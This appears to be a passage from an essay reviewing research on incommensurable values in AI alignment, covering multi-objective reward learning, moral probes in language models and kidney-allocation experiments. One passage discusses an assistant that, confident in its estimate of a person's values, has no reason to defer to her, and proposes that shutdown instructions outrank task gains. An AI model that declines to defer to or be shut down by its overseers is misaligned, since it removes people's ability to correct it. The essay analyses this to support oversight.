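|---|---|---|
| A and B are equally good | May switch | A+ usually wins |
| A and B are unrankable | May switch | Still about even |
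| One is better, but raters can't tell which | May switch | Still about even |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | Gives the same answer | Still about even |

Asking raters the same question again reveals firm disagreement, and slightly improving one option reveals equality. Neither test distinguishes options that can't be ranked from options whose ranking the raters don't know. More facts or time might help if raters lack information, but on the epistemic view of hard cases, even a fully informed rater could be unable to detect the true ranking.

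In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang writes that current AI agents cannot recognise unrankable options, and calls this the Identification Problem. An agent that maximises a weighted sum cannot recognise them because the sum always places one option above the other or ties them. Wang considers two apparent solutions and rejects both.

One approach is to look for the options that no other option dominates, a set engineers call the Pareto front. Suppose a shopper chooses between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. Each bundle contains more of one fruit, so neither dominates, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or can't rank them. Even in an easy choice, neither option may dominate the other. If the objectives are preventing atrocities and eating cake, preventing the Holocaust does not dominate eating a piece of cake.

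The other apparent solution, measuring the entropy of an agent's policy, does not identify hard choices. Entropy is higher the more evenly the agent spreads its probability over the available actions, so a 50/50 split has higher entropy than a 10/90 split. But an agent may split its probability evenly because the options are equally good or because it is uncertain, not only because the options can't be ranked.

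The problem would remain even if everyone agreed about ethics. Wang imagines experts who agree, with complete certainty, that no single set of weights is correct. An agent built around one set of weights would miss the difficulty that these experts would recognise in some choices.

Wang also concludes that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish unrankable options from equal or uncertain ones. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after further thought. Wang is right about a single choice, and probably about uncertainty. But the claim seems too strong about equality, because choosing between A+ and B is also choice behaviour, and the result depends on whether A and B were equally good.

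### Would a richer embedding help?

If the head is too simple, one might hope to compensate with a more detailed embedding. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why this cannot be enough. For each pair of answers, let $\bar p$ be the average probability that raters pick the first. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from this one, and let $q$ be the reward model's prediction. The model's excess loss, compared with a perfect predictor, splits exactly into two parts:

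$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[D(\tilde p \,\|\, q)]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs, and $D$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one probability approximates another and is zero when they are equal. The embedding loss comes from giving different answers the same vector, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single scale can reproduce.

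Their example has three answers with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of raters prefer the first answer to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. Three raters produce this cycle if they rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, from best to worst.

An embedding that keeps only the first coordinate gives answers 1 and 3 the same vector, so the model has to predict an even split between them. An embedding that keeps both coordinates separates all three answers, but the rewards still can't match the raters' preferences. The differences in reward around the cycle must add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. To match the raters, each difference would have to be $\ln 2$, and three of those add up to about 2.08.

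In this example, the richer embedding neither helps nor hurts. With either embedding, the model does best by predicting an even split for every pair, which gives an excess loss of about 0.057 per pair of different answers. This excess is all embedding loss with one coordinate and all agreement cost with two.

Dong and colleagues tested their account on simulated raters and on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As they added dimensions to the embedding, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that a richer embedding can make a reward model worse.

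However, making an embedding more detailed cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because a head that can compute any function of the vector can ignore the extra detail. When the measured total did rise, it was probably because of how the researchers obtained the rewards. For DPO, for instance, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards over items that the embedding had merged, without refitting the rewards. Their evidence better supports the more modest claim that a detailed embedding exposes conflicts which a single reward then fails to fit.

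Dong and colleagues model a process that trains the embedding and the rewards together, with each round making high-reward answers more common in the next round's data. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next, and that the process can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same reward. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss increased.

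These conflicts are between annotators, not within one person. Each rater in the model can rank every option on a private scale, with some random noise, and the cycles appear only when the researchers pool the raters' judgments.

The mathematics still applies to one person whose choices vary, and it doesn't require a cycle. For A+, A and B, the differences needed to match the raters are 2.94, 0 and 0, which also don't add up to zero. The poor fit in the table of A+, A and B is therefore entirely agreement cost. If a person has only two values and the weight on them varies from one choice to the next, most of their choices between any two options will match the one their median weight would produce, so majority cycles cannot occur, although the small-improvement pattern still can.

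### A fourth label

Drago and colleagues change the rater's question in their method, comparison-based reinforcement learning. A person compares two courses of action and labels the first better, the second better, the two equal, or the two incomparable. The system then learns a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective.

Their model extends Bradley-Terry. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first option's lead over the second on two objectives. Each label gets a score:

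| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ |
| Second is better | $-(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ |
| Equal | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\,\lvert\delta_1 - \delta_2\rvert/\sqrt{2} + \beta$ |

The probability of a label is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the person answers "equal" or "incomparable", and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict. With more objectives, the last score uses the standard deviation of the leads. If there is only one objective and the person never uses the last two labels, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

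The student's earlier options are A = (9, 2), B = (3, 8) and A+ = (9.5, 2). With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, as in the researchers' simulation, the probability of "incomparable" is 94% for A against B and 95% for A+ against B, so the small improvement does not settle the choice. A large improvement can, because for options this far apart, a preference becomes more likely than "incomparable" once the gain on one value is nearly six times the loss on the other. The model therefore behaves much like one that permits any weight from about 0.15 to 0.85.

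The method works less well with more values. Drago and colleagues show that with four or more objectives, no setting of $\gamma$ both handles every strong conflict correctly and guarantees that an option ahead on everything is more likely to count as better than as incomparable. With four values, an option that gains a great deal on one and loses nothing on the others would most likely be labeled "incomparable", because the standard deviation is high whenever the leads are uneven, even if none of them is negative.

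### Why the fourth label makes learning harder

Training is easiest when the loss is convex, because a search that keeps moving downhill then ends at the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no acceptable model has a convex loss for every label. They count a model as acceptable if its most likely label is "incomparable" when each option is far ahead on some objective, "equal" when the options don't differ, and a preference when one option is far ahead on everything.

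In the example, the obstacle is that the loss for the label "incomparable" is not convex. The loss is 0.07 when the difference between the options is (6, −6) or (−6, 6), but 1.74 at the midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than the average of its two ends.

A less decisive model runs into the same problem. Suppose that all four losses were convex along the line from $(-x, x)$ to $(x, -x)$, extended without limit:

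- A convex function that approaches a finite limit in both directions must be constant. "Incomparable" is the likeliest of the four labels at both ends, so its probability there is at least a quarter and its loss is finite. Its probability must therefore equal some number $c$ everywhere on the line.
- At the midpoint "equal" is likelier than "incomparable", so $c$ is less than a half. At both ends "equal" is less likely than $c$, so its loss rises in both directions. A convex loss that has started to rise keeps rising without limit, so the probability of "equal" falls to zero.
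- The two preference labels then share the remaining $1 - c$ at each end. Neither can exceed $c$, and $c$ is less than a half, so neither falls to zero. Their losses are finite at both ends too, which makes their probabilities constant.
- Three of the four probabilities are now constant, so the fourth must be as well. But the probability of "equal" fell to zero, which is a contradiction.

In practice, training may therefore stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Drago and colleagues' bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" labels and does not shrink with more data. They describe a procedure that finds the best solution for two objectives, but leave the problem open for three.

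The method also requires developers to specify the number of objectives in advance. That is reasonable for a self-driving car if its engineers have decided to measure speed and safety, but much less so for moral advice, since pluralists don't agree on how many basic values there are. Developers could try several numbers and keep the one that gives the best predictions of new comparisons.

Even unlimited data would not fully determine the vectors, because the labels depend only on the sum of the leads and on their spread. With two objectives, we cannot tell from the labels which coordinate is which or, unless $\gamma$ is known, how far apart the objectives are. With three or more, we can rotate the vectors around the line on which all coordinates are equal without changing the probability of any label. A coordinate may then mix several values, so nobody could read it as "devotion". The data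 do determine the sum of the objectives, but a single reward would also provide that.

The only experiment used a simulated expert on a grid of 25 squares. The objectives were to reach a target in one corner, stay near the top row and avoid obstacles. With only the first two objectives, the system recovered both well from 5,000 comparisons. When the researchers added the third, the system's estimates of the other two included part of the penalty for obstacles. The expert followed the model exactly, and the researchers gave the system the correct value of $\gamma$, so the experiment does not test whether people use the four labels in this way.

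### Can people use the label?

Wang doubts that raters can identify incommensurability, because most people have no concept of it. A rater who chose "incomparable" might only be unsure or indifferent. Experts could draw the distinction more reliably, but a small group of experts would not represent the public.

Raters may not need the concept, however. Drago and colleagues take their distinction between indifference and indecision from the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok, who defined it in 2006 in terms of choices. Eliaz and Ok's criterion works like the small-improvement test, so developers could add slightly improved answers to their data and check whether the improvement settles raters' choices. This would take many more comparisons, and it still would not distinguish answers that cannot be ranked from answers that raters do not know how to rank.

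Psychologists and economists have also studied when people put off choices. According to Drago and colleagues' survey of this research, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people defer more often when the options conflict more. Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that consumers defer more often when the options are similarly attractive. These results suggest that a "can't choose" button would collect near-ties as well as conflicts, so it could not replace separate labels for "equal" and "incomparable".

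An experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, published in 2022, bears more directly on forced choice. People who could defer the choice chose more consistently than people who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did. This is good evidence that forced choice adds inconsistency to the data, but it does not show that people defer for the same reasons when the question is moral.

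### Reward models that must agree

Wang proposes a different remedy, which leaves the individual reward models unchanged but would give an agent several of them, each with slightly different weights on the same objectives. The agent would prefer an option if all the models score it highest, and treat the choice as hard if they conflict. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's model of permissible rankings, and it passes the small-improvement test for the same reason. Wang offers it as a conceptual possibility and has not tested it.

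The right set of models is hard to obtain. If developers trained ten reward models on the same forced choices, they would get ten estimates of the same rewards. Any disagreement between the models would come from chance or a shortage of data, so the agent would misclassify uncertainty about the rewards as a hard choice. Wang similarly distinguishes this proposal from robust optimisation, which allows for a range of weights because the correct ones are unknown.

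Separate comparisons for each value would be a better source. Some researchers already ask raters about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as Drago and colleagues report. A developer could train one scale on each set of answers and combine the scales using a range of weights. Choosing that range would still be a moral decision. If the weights vary freely, the combined scales will all score two options equally only when the options match on every value, so the agent would treat some pairs that are equally good overall as hard choices.

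In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that the missing label affects human control of AI as well as the quality of its advice. They consider an assistant that learns a person's values from her choices and can then act, do nothing or defer to her. She has two scales of value. When she has to choose between options she cannot compare, she combines the scales with a weight that varies slightly each time.

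Suppose her weight on devotion averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. She always picks A+ over A, picks A over B half the time, and picks A+ over B about 66% of the time. An assistant that assumes a single scale interprets some of her choices as mistakes, and finds more of them where her values conflict. If the assistant is certain of its estimate, it has no reason to defer to her, because her apparent mistakes could only make the outcome worse. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that alignment methods based on forced choices are flawed from the start.

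If she is rational and can answer "incomparable", and the assistant learns a vector of utilities, deferring to her is never a dominated action, though it may not be the best one. The result fails if she makes ordinary mistakes and the assistant is certain about her values. The assistant therefore has to allow for its uncertainty about her values as well as her incomplete preferences.

Drago and colleagues' method and Wang's ensemble could work together. The fourth label improves the data, while the ensemble replaces the single score with a read-out that can leave options unranked. An ensemble trained only on forced choices would lack evidence about which pairs to leave unranked, and a head that returns one number couldn't use the fourth label.

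### Do written principles avoid the problem?

Developers can also give a model principles in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, then trains on the results. Although this seems to avoid numerical weights, Austin Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* that the model still develops an implicit weighting during training, which even its designers cannot easily inspect. This happens because "Be helpful and harmless" does not specify which principle to favour when the two conflict, and the model has to favour one in each case. Wang also places the weighing in training, where the method still relies on a single reward or loss.

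Spizzirri similarly argues that methods that keep several objectives separate "defer commensuration" but do not eliminate it. These methods can store a conflict without weighing it, but a system that acts must eventually select one option, whether by implicit weighting, by arbitrary choice or by asking a person.

The argument works for principles that only list values, but some principles also set priorities among them. "Return what you borrow, unless the owner is out of his mind" settles Plato's case of the borrowed weapon in advance without weights. Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict priority of this kind for one narrow conflict, so that an instruction to shut down outranks any gain on the assistant's task. Such rules are plausible where one side clearly matters more. Nobody has written a convincing one for Sartre's student, and a rule that always put resistance before devotion would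 impose an answer without justifying it.

Postponing the weighing until the system acts can also be worthwhile, because weighing during training may leave the system with only a reward for each answer. If the system waits, it still has both claims and can consider whether the student's mother is able to travel. It can also record afterwards that he still owes her a letter.

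## What do language models show, in their internal vectors and in their answers?

A language model can put off weighing devotion against resistance only if its internal vectors still contain both claims when it answers. Some researchers have searched those vectors for moral values and found information about several at once. Others have tested whether models ever decline to choose, and the answers nearly always pick a side.

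### How to find a direction

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a vector for every token. To find a probe direction for care, a researcher collects sentences about care or harm and neutral sentences, runs them through the model, and averages each sentence's token vectors at one layer into a single vector $x$. A linear probe gives each sentence the score $w \cdot x + b$. Training adjusts the list of numbers $w$ and the constant $b$ until the care sentences score above zero and the neutral ones below. The probe direction is the direction of $w$. A simpler method finds a direction by subtracting the average vector of the neutral sentences from the average vector of the care sentences.

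Both methods pick up any difference between the two sets of sentences, moral or not. Suppose one coordinate tracks moral content and another tracks storytelling. If the care sentences average (3, 2) and the neutral ones average (1, 2), the difference is (2, 0), which is purely moral. If the care sentences are also more like stories and average (3, 5), the difference is (2, 3). Its squared length is 4 + 9 = 13, and storytelling contributes 9 of that, or about 69%. A probe that used this direction would still sort the sentences correctly.

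A successful probe therefore shows that a simple read-out can tell the two sets apart, but not why they differ or whether the model uses the difference when it answers. To test whether it does, researchers change the vectors along the direction while the model runs and see whether its answers change.

Small samples cause another problem. With 64 training sentences and 2,048 numbers per vector, some probe can almost always separate the sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new sentences is informative.

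### Six moral foundations

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgement to concerns about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The three models were from the OLMo family and had not been trained as chatbots. They had between 1.5 and 7.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each foundation had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Eight of the 40 pairs were used for testing.

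The probes correctly classified nearly all the new sentences, and their directions were distinct but related. At a middle layer of the smallest model, the average cosine between two foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75°. Six non-moral probes, built in the same way for features such as tense, topic and sentiment, had an average cosine of 0.013, almost a right angle. The moral directions therefore share something that a contrast with neutral text alone does not produce. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that what they share could be emotional charge, since moral sentences also tend to be moving or upsetting, and did not run the experiment that would distinguish emotional charge from moral content.

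All the cosines between foundations were positive. At that middle layer, they ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. Yet care and authority clash in one of the paper's examples, in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more pain. Someone who looked for conflict in opposite directions would miss this clash and conclude that all six values support one another.

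### Fifteen kinds of dilemma

The six foundations form 15 pairs. For each pair, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 short scenarios in which the two foundations conflict, starting from handwritten examples. A separate probe for each pair learned to distinguish that pair's scenarios from matched neutral sentences. The probes averaged 94% accuracy on new text, but each test had only about four items, and the average uses only the layer where each probe scored highest.

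Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of each dilemma's direction lies in the plane of its two component values. Let $d$ be the dilemma's direction, with length 1, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, in the plane of care and authority. The share of $d$ in the plane is

$$S = (d \cdot e_1)^2 + (d \cdot e_2)^2.$$

$S$ would be 1 if the dilemma's direction were only a mixture of the two values, and about 0.001 for a random direction in 2,048 dimensions. Across the 15 kinds of dilemma, $S$ averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 when the direction was measured against the planes of foundations not in the dilemma. These figures again use the best layer for each pair, which exaggerates the gap. Averaged over all layers, the scores were 0.091 and 0.039.

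The gap is small, but it appeared at every layer of the smallest model and recurred in the other two. Dilemmas that share a value also had more similar directions than dilemmas that do not, with an average cosine of 0.273 against 0.196 at the layer where the difference was largest. This is good evidence that the vectors for a dilemma contain some information about which two values it involves.

### Is the remainder tension?

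Reblitz-Richardson goes further, concluding from the other 88% of each dilemma's direction that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The experiment cannot establish this, because the neutral sentences lack the two values as well as the conflict. A direction that separates dilemmas from neutral text could equally reflect the presence of two values, drama, or a narrative style.

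The paper has no control scenarios that contain both values without a conflict, such as a story in which a nurse relieves a patient's pain by following the protocol exactly. If the care-authority probe scored that story as highly as the dilemmas, it would be detecting the presence of care and authority, not the tension between them.

The paper also explains the remainder differently in two passages. One explanation is that it probably reflects a difference in style, since the single-value sentences are plain statements and the dilemmas are brief stories. The other is that it encodes trade-offs and tension. Some direct evidence supports the style explanation. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped all the directions by similarity, the dilemmas formed a cluster apart from the single foundations, but this separation vanished once everything outside the space of the six foundations was removed.

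Large remainders are also normal for directions of this kind. Reblitz-Richardson made a second estimate of each foundation's direction by subtracting averages, using vignettes that other researchers had written. In the largest model, the cosine between the two estimates for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Squaring a cosine gives the share of one direction that lies along the other, so two estimates of "care" or "loyalty" had at most about 4% in common. These estimates were rough, with only five vignettes per foundation. Still, a 96% remainder does not show that the care direction represents something beyond care, so an 88% remainder for dilemmas is weak evidence that conflict adds anything.

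The paper also argues that both values contribute almost equally to the part of the direction inside the plane, as if the model had not yet favoured either one. But text that mentions both values would produce this balance even without a conflict. The nurse in the example has already given the painkiller, so the text includes the outcome of the conflict. If some scenarios end in favour of care and others in favour of authority, a probe trained on all of them would look balanced even if the vector for each scenario leaned towards the value that prevailed.

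### Distinct values or one kind of good?

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find a direction for each moral foundation in a model's internal vectors, they contrasted scenarios about that foundation with scenarios about the other foundations or about breaches of social convention, rather than with neutral text. They then tested whether each direction picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about that foundation. The directions for all five foundations did so in all seven models without chatbot training, though the separation was sometimes slight.

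They also tested whether the directions affect answers by adding a multiple of one foundation's direction to a model's internal vectors while it filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's ratings for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount added, and fell when the researchers subtracted it. Answers to questions about politics and Schwartz's values also changed. This is much better evidence than a probe alone that models can use these directions. However, the questionnaire scores each foundation separately, so it doesn't show what a model does when care and authority call for different actions.

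*Value Entanglement*, by Seong Hah Cho, Junyi Li and Anna Leshinskaya, tested whether models keep moral goodness separate from other kinds of goodness. The test sentences described 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was only 0.05 for people, but 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to an error-free sentence about paying for clean water.

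A second set of sentences placed an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch, in the background of each action. Some models rated the object as less valuable when the action was wrong. For GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, the correlation between the object's rated value and the morality of the action was 0.46. The large commercial models' answers did not show this effect. Conversely, grammar and price had little effect on moral ratings.

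Cho and colleagues then reversed the part of Qwen2.5 7B's vectors that lay along the moral direction. At the most effective layer, the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. The model's vectors had contained better information about price than its answers reflected, and the moral signal had interfered with it.

Two studies report distinct directions, and the third reports that different kinds of good are correlated. Both findings can be true, because Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions themselves, whereas Cho and colleagues compared the positions of sentences along them. Suppose morality is the direction (1, 0), grammar is (0, 1), and three sentences have the vectors (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The cosine between the directions is 0, but the correlation between the positions is 1. The cosine of 0.013 also comes from comparing non-moral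 concepts, including grammar, with one another, so it does not show that grammar is separate from morality.

The cosines between foundations' directions also depend on what each foundation is contrasted with. Every foundation's direction includes whatever moral sentences have in common if the contrast is neutral text, while contrasting one foundation with the others subtracts that common part. If a researcher contrasts each of five foundations with the average of the other four, the five differences add up to zero. If the differences are also equally long, their average pairwise cosine must be −0.25 whatever the model has learned, for the same reason that centring people's ratings creates opposition on Schwartz's circle. Cosines from the two designs are therefore not comparable.

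### Coin tosses and kidneys

Unlike the experiments above, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to make a hard choice. The models had to decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients could differ in age, number of daily drinks before diagnosis, and number of dependents. The 14 scenarios came from an earlier study of human participants, and each model answered each one 60 times.

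Across the scenarios, 17% of people's choices went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This difference alone does not show that people were undecided. Sixty runs of one model resemble one person answering 60 times, whereas the human figure comes from different people, who can disagree even when each has firmly decided.

The more direct test added the option of tossing a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used it across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more often than the other models, though still much less often than people. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with options to say that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The models still rarely declined to choose, although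 the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These options could help to separate near-equality ("too similar") from ignorance ("more information"), but none of them lets a person say that neither patient has the stronger claim and that the claims are not equal. The coin toss is even more ambiguous. A person may choose it because the patients seem equal, because they seem impossible to rank, or to avoid deciding who lives. Someone else who cannot rank them may pick a patient because a coin toss seems a terrible way to allocate a kidney. The study shows that these models are more decisive than people, but it cannot show how much of the human indecision arises because people cannot rank the patients.

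The models' own coin tosses can be just as hard to interpret. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always tossed the coin in two scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank. Those scenarios contain no conflict, so the model probably treated drinking as irrelevant and the patients as equal. At a very high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 tossed the coin almost every time but also produced a lot of gibberish.

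### Strict priorities

Another experiment compared eight patients who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The researchers had answers from 289 people for all 28 pairs of patients. People generally put age before drinking, but could still favour an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient almost regardless of drinking or cancer history.

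DeepSeek's pattern is close to a lexicographic rule, which works like alphabetical order. It compares two options on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only if they tie. With three yes-or-no attributes, a weighted sum can copy this rule exactly. Give 4 points for youth, 2 for rare drinking and 1 for good health, and the eight patients score from 7 down to 0. From best to worst, they would win these shares of their comparisons:

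| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rule | 100% | 86% | 71% | 57% | 43% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 81% | 72% | 53% | 47% | 31% | 16% | 0% |

A model can therefore make no trade-offs between two values and still behave as if it used a single score. The rule also ranks every pair of different patients, so no choice between them is hard under this rule.

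Some of these priorities depended on how the researchers asked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when all the questions came in one conversation, but age before drinking when each question came in a new one. A firm answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has a settled ranking.

### Training on people's indecision

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on the decisions of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They used the first 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, for training and the last 10 for testing. Before this training, none of the four models ever tossed the coin. Afterwards they did so in a substantial fraction of cases, and they predicted people's decisions more accurately:

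| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41% | 56% |

A small neural network that learned from these decisions alone reached 67%, so the language models' general knowledge gave them no advantage.

After training, the models sometimes expressed indecision by tossing a coin, but more than 60% of their tosses came where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed the coin. This may be little better than chance. Before training, the models never tossed the coin, and they matched 54% to 58% of people's decisions when it wasn't an option but only 41% to 46% when it was. The drop suggests that people tossed it roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time. If so, 75% to 80% of random tosses would come where the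 person had chosen a patient.

Part of the problem may be that people hesitate over different cases. The models received only a description of the two patients, so their predictions could not reflect who was deciding. If three people in ten toss the coin over a pair, even a perfect model of the group would often be wrong about an individual. In a separate test, a small network trained on 20 decisions by one person predicted that person's next 20 with 76% accuracy, coin tosses included, so people's indecision seems to follow personal patterns. Putting the same 20 decisions in a large language model's prompt helped much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 47% to 54%, while GPT-4o fell from 48% to 44%.

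### A silent rule for incomparable bundles

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests models on non-moral questions that have a provably correct answer. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to dates. Would they rather have an apple and a date, or a banana and a cherry? The ranking of single fruits does not settle this, because they prefer the apple to both fruits in the other bundle but prefer both of those fruits to the date.

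The correct method tests for a form of dominance by counting how many items in each bundle come from the person's top one, top two, top three and top four fruits. The apple and date give (1, 1, 1, 2), while the banana and cherry give (0, 1, 2, 2). The first bundle is ahead on the first count and behind on the third, so neither dominates and the right answer is that nobody can tell which the person prefers.

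GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B almost always gave an answer anyway. All four followed a lexicographic rule that favours the bundle with the single best item, and few responses described this as an assumption. The models applied the rule even when choosing between one top item and 20 lower-ranked ones. Letting them write and run code did not help on these questions, because they built the same rule into their programs.

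The right answer here reflects missing information. The person may know which bundle they want, so the design distinguishes known preferences from unknown ones but does not test for options that cannot be ranked. The results are still relevant to such options because the models replaced a partial order with a complete ranking, usually without saying so. In a moral case, a user might mistake this default ranking for a considered judgement about which value matters more.

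A model that answers "incomparable" can also be wrong. In another task, the models received a list of comparisons and had to work out whether a chain of them ranked one item above another. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and called items incomparable when a chain existed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended instead to rank items that no chain connected. Offering "not enough information" as one of several choices helped Gemini, but Claude then chose it for some pairs that the list ranked.

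### Looking for the effect of a small improvement

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) fits utility functions to models' preferences. Like a single reward, a fitted utility cannot distinguish options that can't be ranked from options that are equal or whose ranking is unknown. The model's individual choices might help distinguish them. The function predicts that a small improvement to one of two evenly matched options will settle the choice. If it repeatedly doesn't, the options may be unrankable rather than equal.

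Two of the kidney scenarios come close to a small-improvement test, although Dickerson and colleagues did not present them as one. In the first, both patients are 32 and do not drink, but one has one dependant and the other has two. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the patient with one dependant 48% of the time. In the second, the patients are the same except that the one with one dependant has one drink a day and the one with two dependants has two drinks a day. The model chose the patient with one dependant every time.

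A difference of one drink a day settled the choice completely, which suggests that the model had treated the two patients as equal. If it had treated them as unrankable, the split should have stayed close to even. But the evidence is thin, because both patients' drinking changed between the scenarios, one drink a day may not be a small difference, and the model had its earlier answers in context. The first scenario also involves little conflict, since the patients differ in only one respect.

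The usual form of the test is hard to apply to models that almost never split their choices. A better version would let the model answer "neither is better" and then improve one option in small steps, to see how much improvement it takes to change that answer. The test would also have to supply every relevant fact, because a model could keep giving that answer only because it lacks information. It would also need to use recent models, since those in these experiments are all older than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

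## Does having to choose impose a tradeoff anyway?

A system can store devotion and resistance as separate numbers and leave staying and joining unranked, but Sartre's student still has to choose. Let staying again be A = (9, 2) and joining B = (3, 8), with devotion first. If he joins, he gives up 6 points of devotion for 6 of resistance. A sceptic can infer that he values a point of resistance at least as much as a point of devotion, and that anyone who watched enough of his choices could work out his exchange rate between the two. Economists use this method, called revealed preference, to infer what shoppers want from what they buy. If it works for the student, storing the values separately makes no practical difference.

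### Picking is not judging

The inference assumes that he joined because he judged joining to be at least as good as not joining, but he may have picked arbitrarily. *There are no coherence theorems* calls the attitude behind such a choice a preferential gap and gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who has to take one may choose arbitrarily without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the choice, and it might not.

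Repeated choices can distinguish the two attitudes. If someone splits her choices about evenly between A and B, and also between A+ and B, no fixed exchange rate fits her choices. The sceptic can reply that her rate varies from day to day, which would produce nearly the same pattern. But then her choices reveal a range of rates, which is what a pluralist wanted the system to store.

The sceptic has a better argument, however, which is that varying the rate can leave an agent with less of both values. Suppose one choice offers either 5 points of devotion or 4 of resistance, and a later one offers either 4 of devotion or 5 of resistance. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, both choices are hard. Someone who picks resistance first and devotion second ends up with 4 points of each, when the opposite picks would have given 5 of each. Any fixed rate would have prevented this. So perhaps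 an agent must either act on a single exchange rate or waste some of what it values.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than it began. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such trades to defend all the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. The pump against incomplete preferences, which Chang suggested in 1997, would work on the student like this:

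1. He holds A+, a place at home with work nearby.
2. Someone offers him B in exchange. He does not prefer A+ to B, so he may accept.
3. Someone offers him A in exchange for B. He does not prefer B to A, so he may accept again.

He now has A, although he could have kept A+, which he prefers. But his preferences didn't require either swap. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a rule against taking any option worse than one already turned down. The rule protects him, because after giving up A+ for B he must refuse A and keep B. He loses nothing by his own standards, since he does not prefer A to B.

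The rule never forces him to act against his preferences, as long as they are transitive, he knows which offers are coming, and he can predict his own later choices. Suppose he has turned down X and now faces P and Q, and the rule forbids P because P is worse than X. This would force him to act against his preferences only if Q were worse than P. But then P and Q would both be worse than X, and he would have foreseen this and not turned X down.

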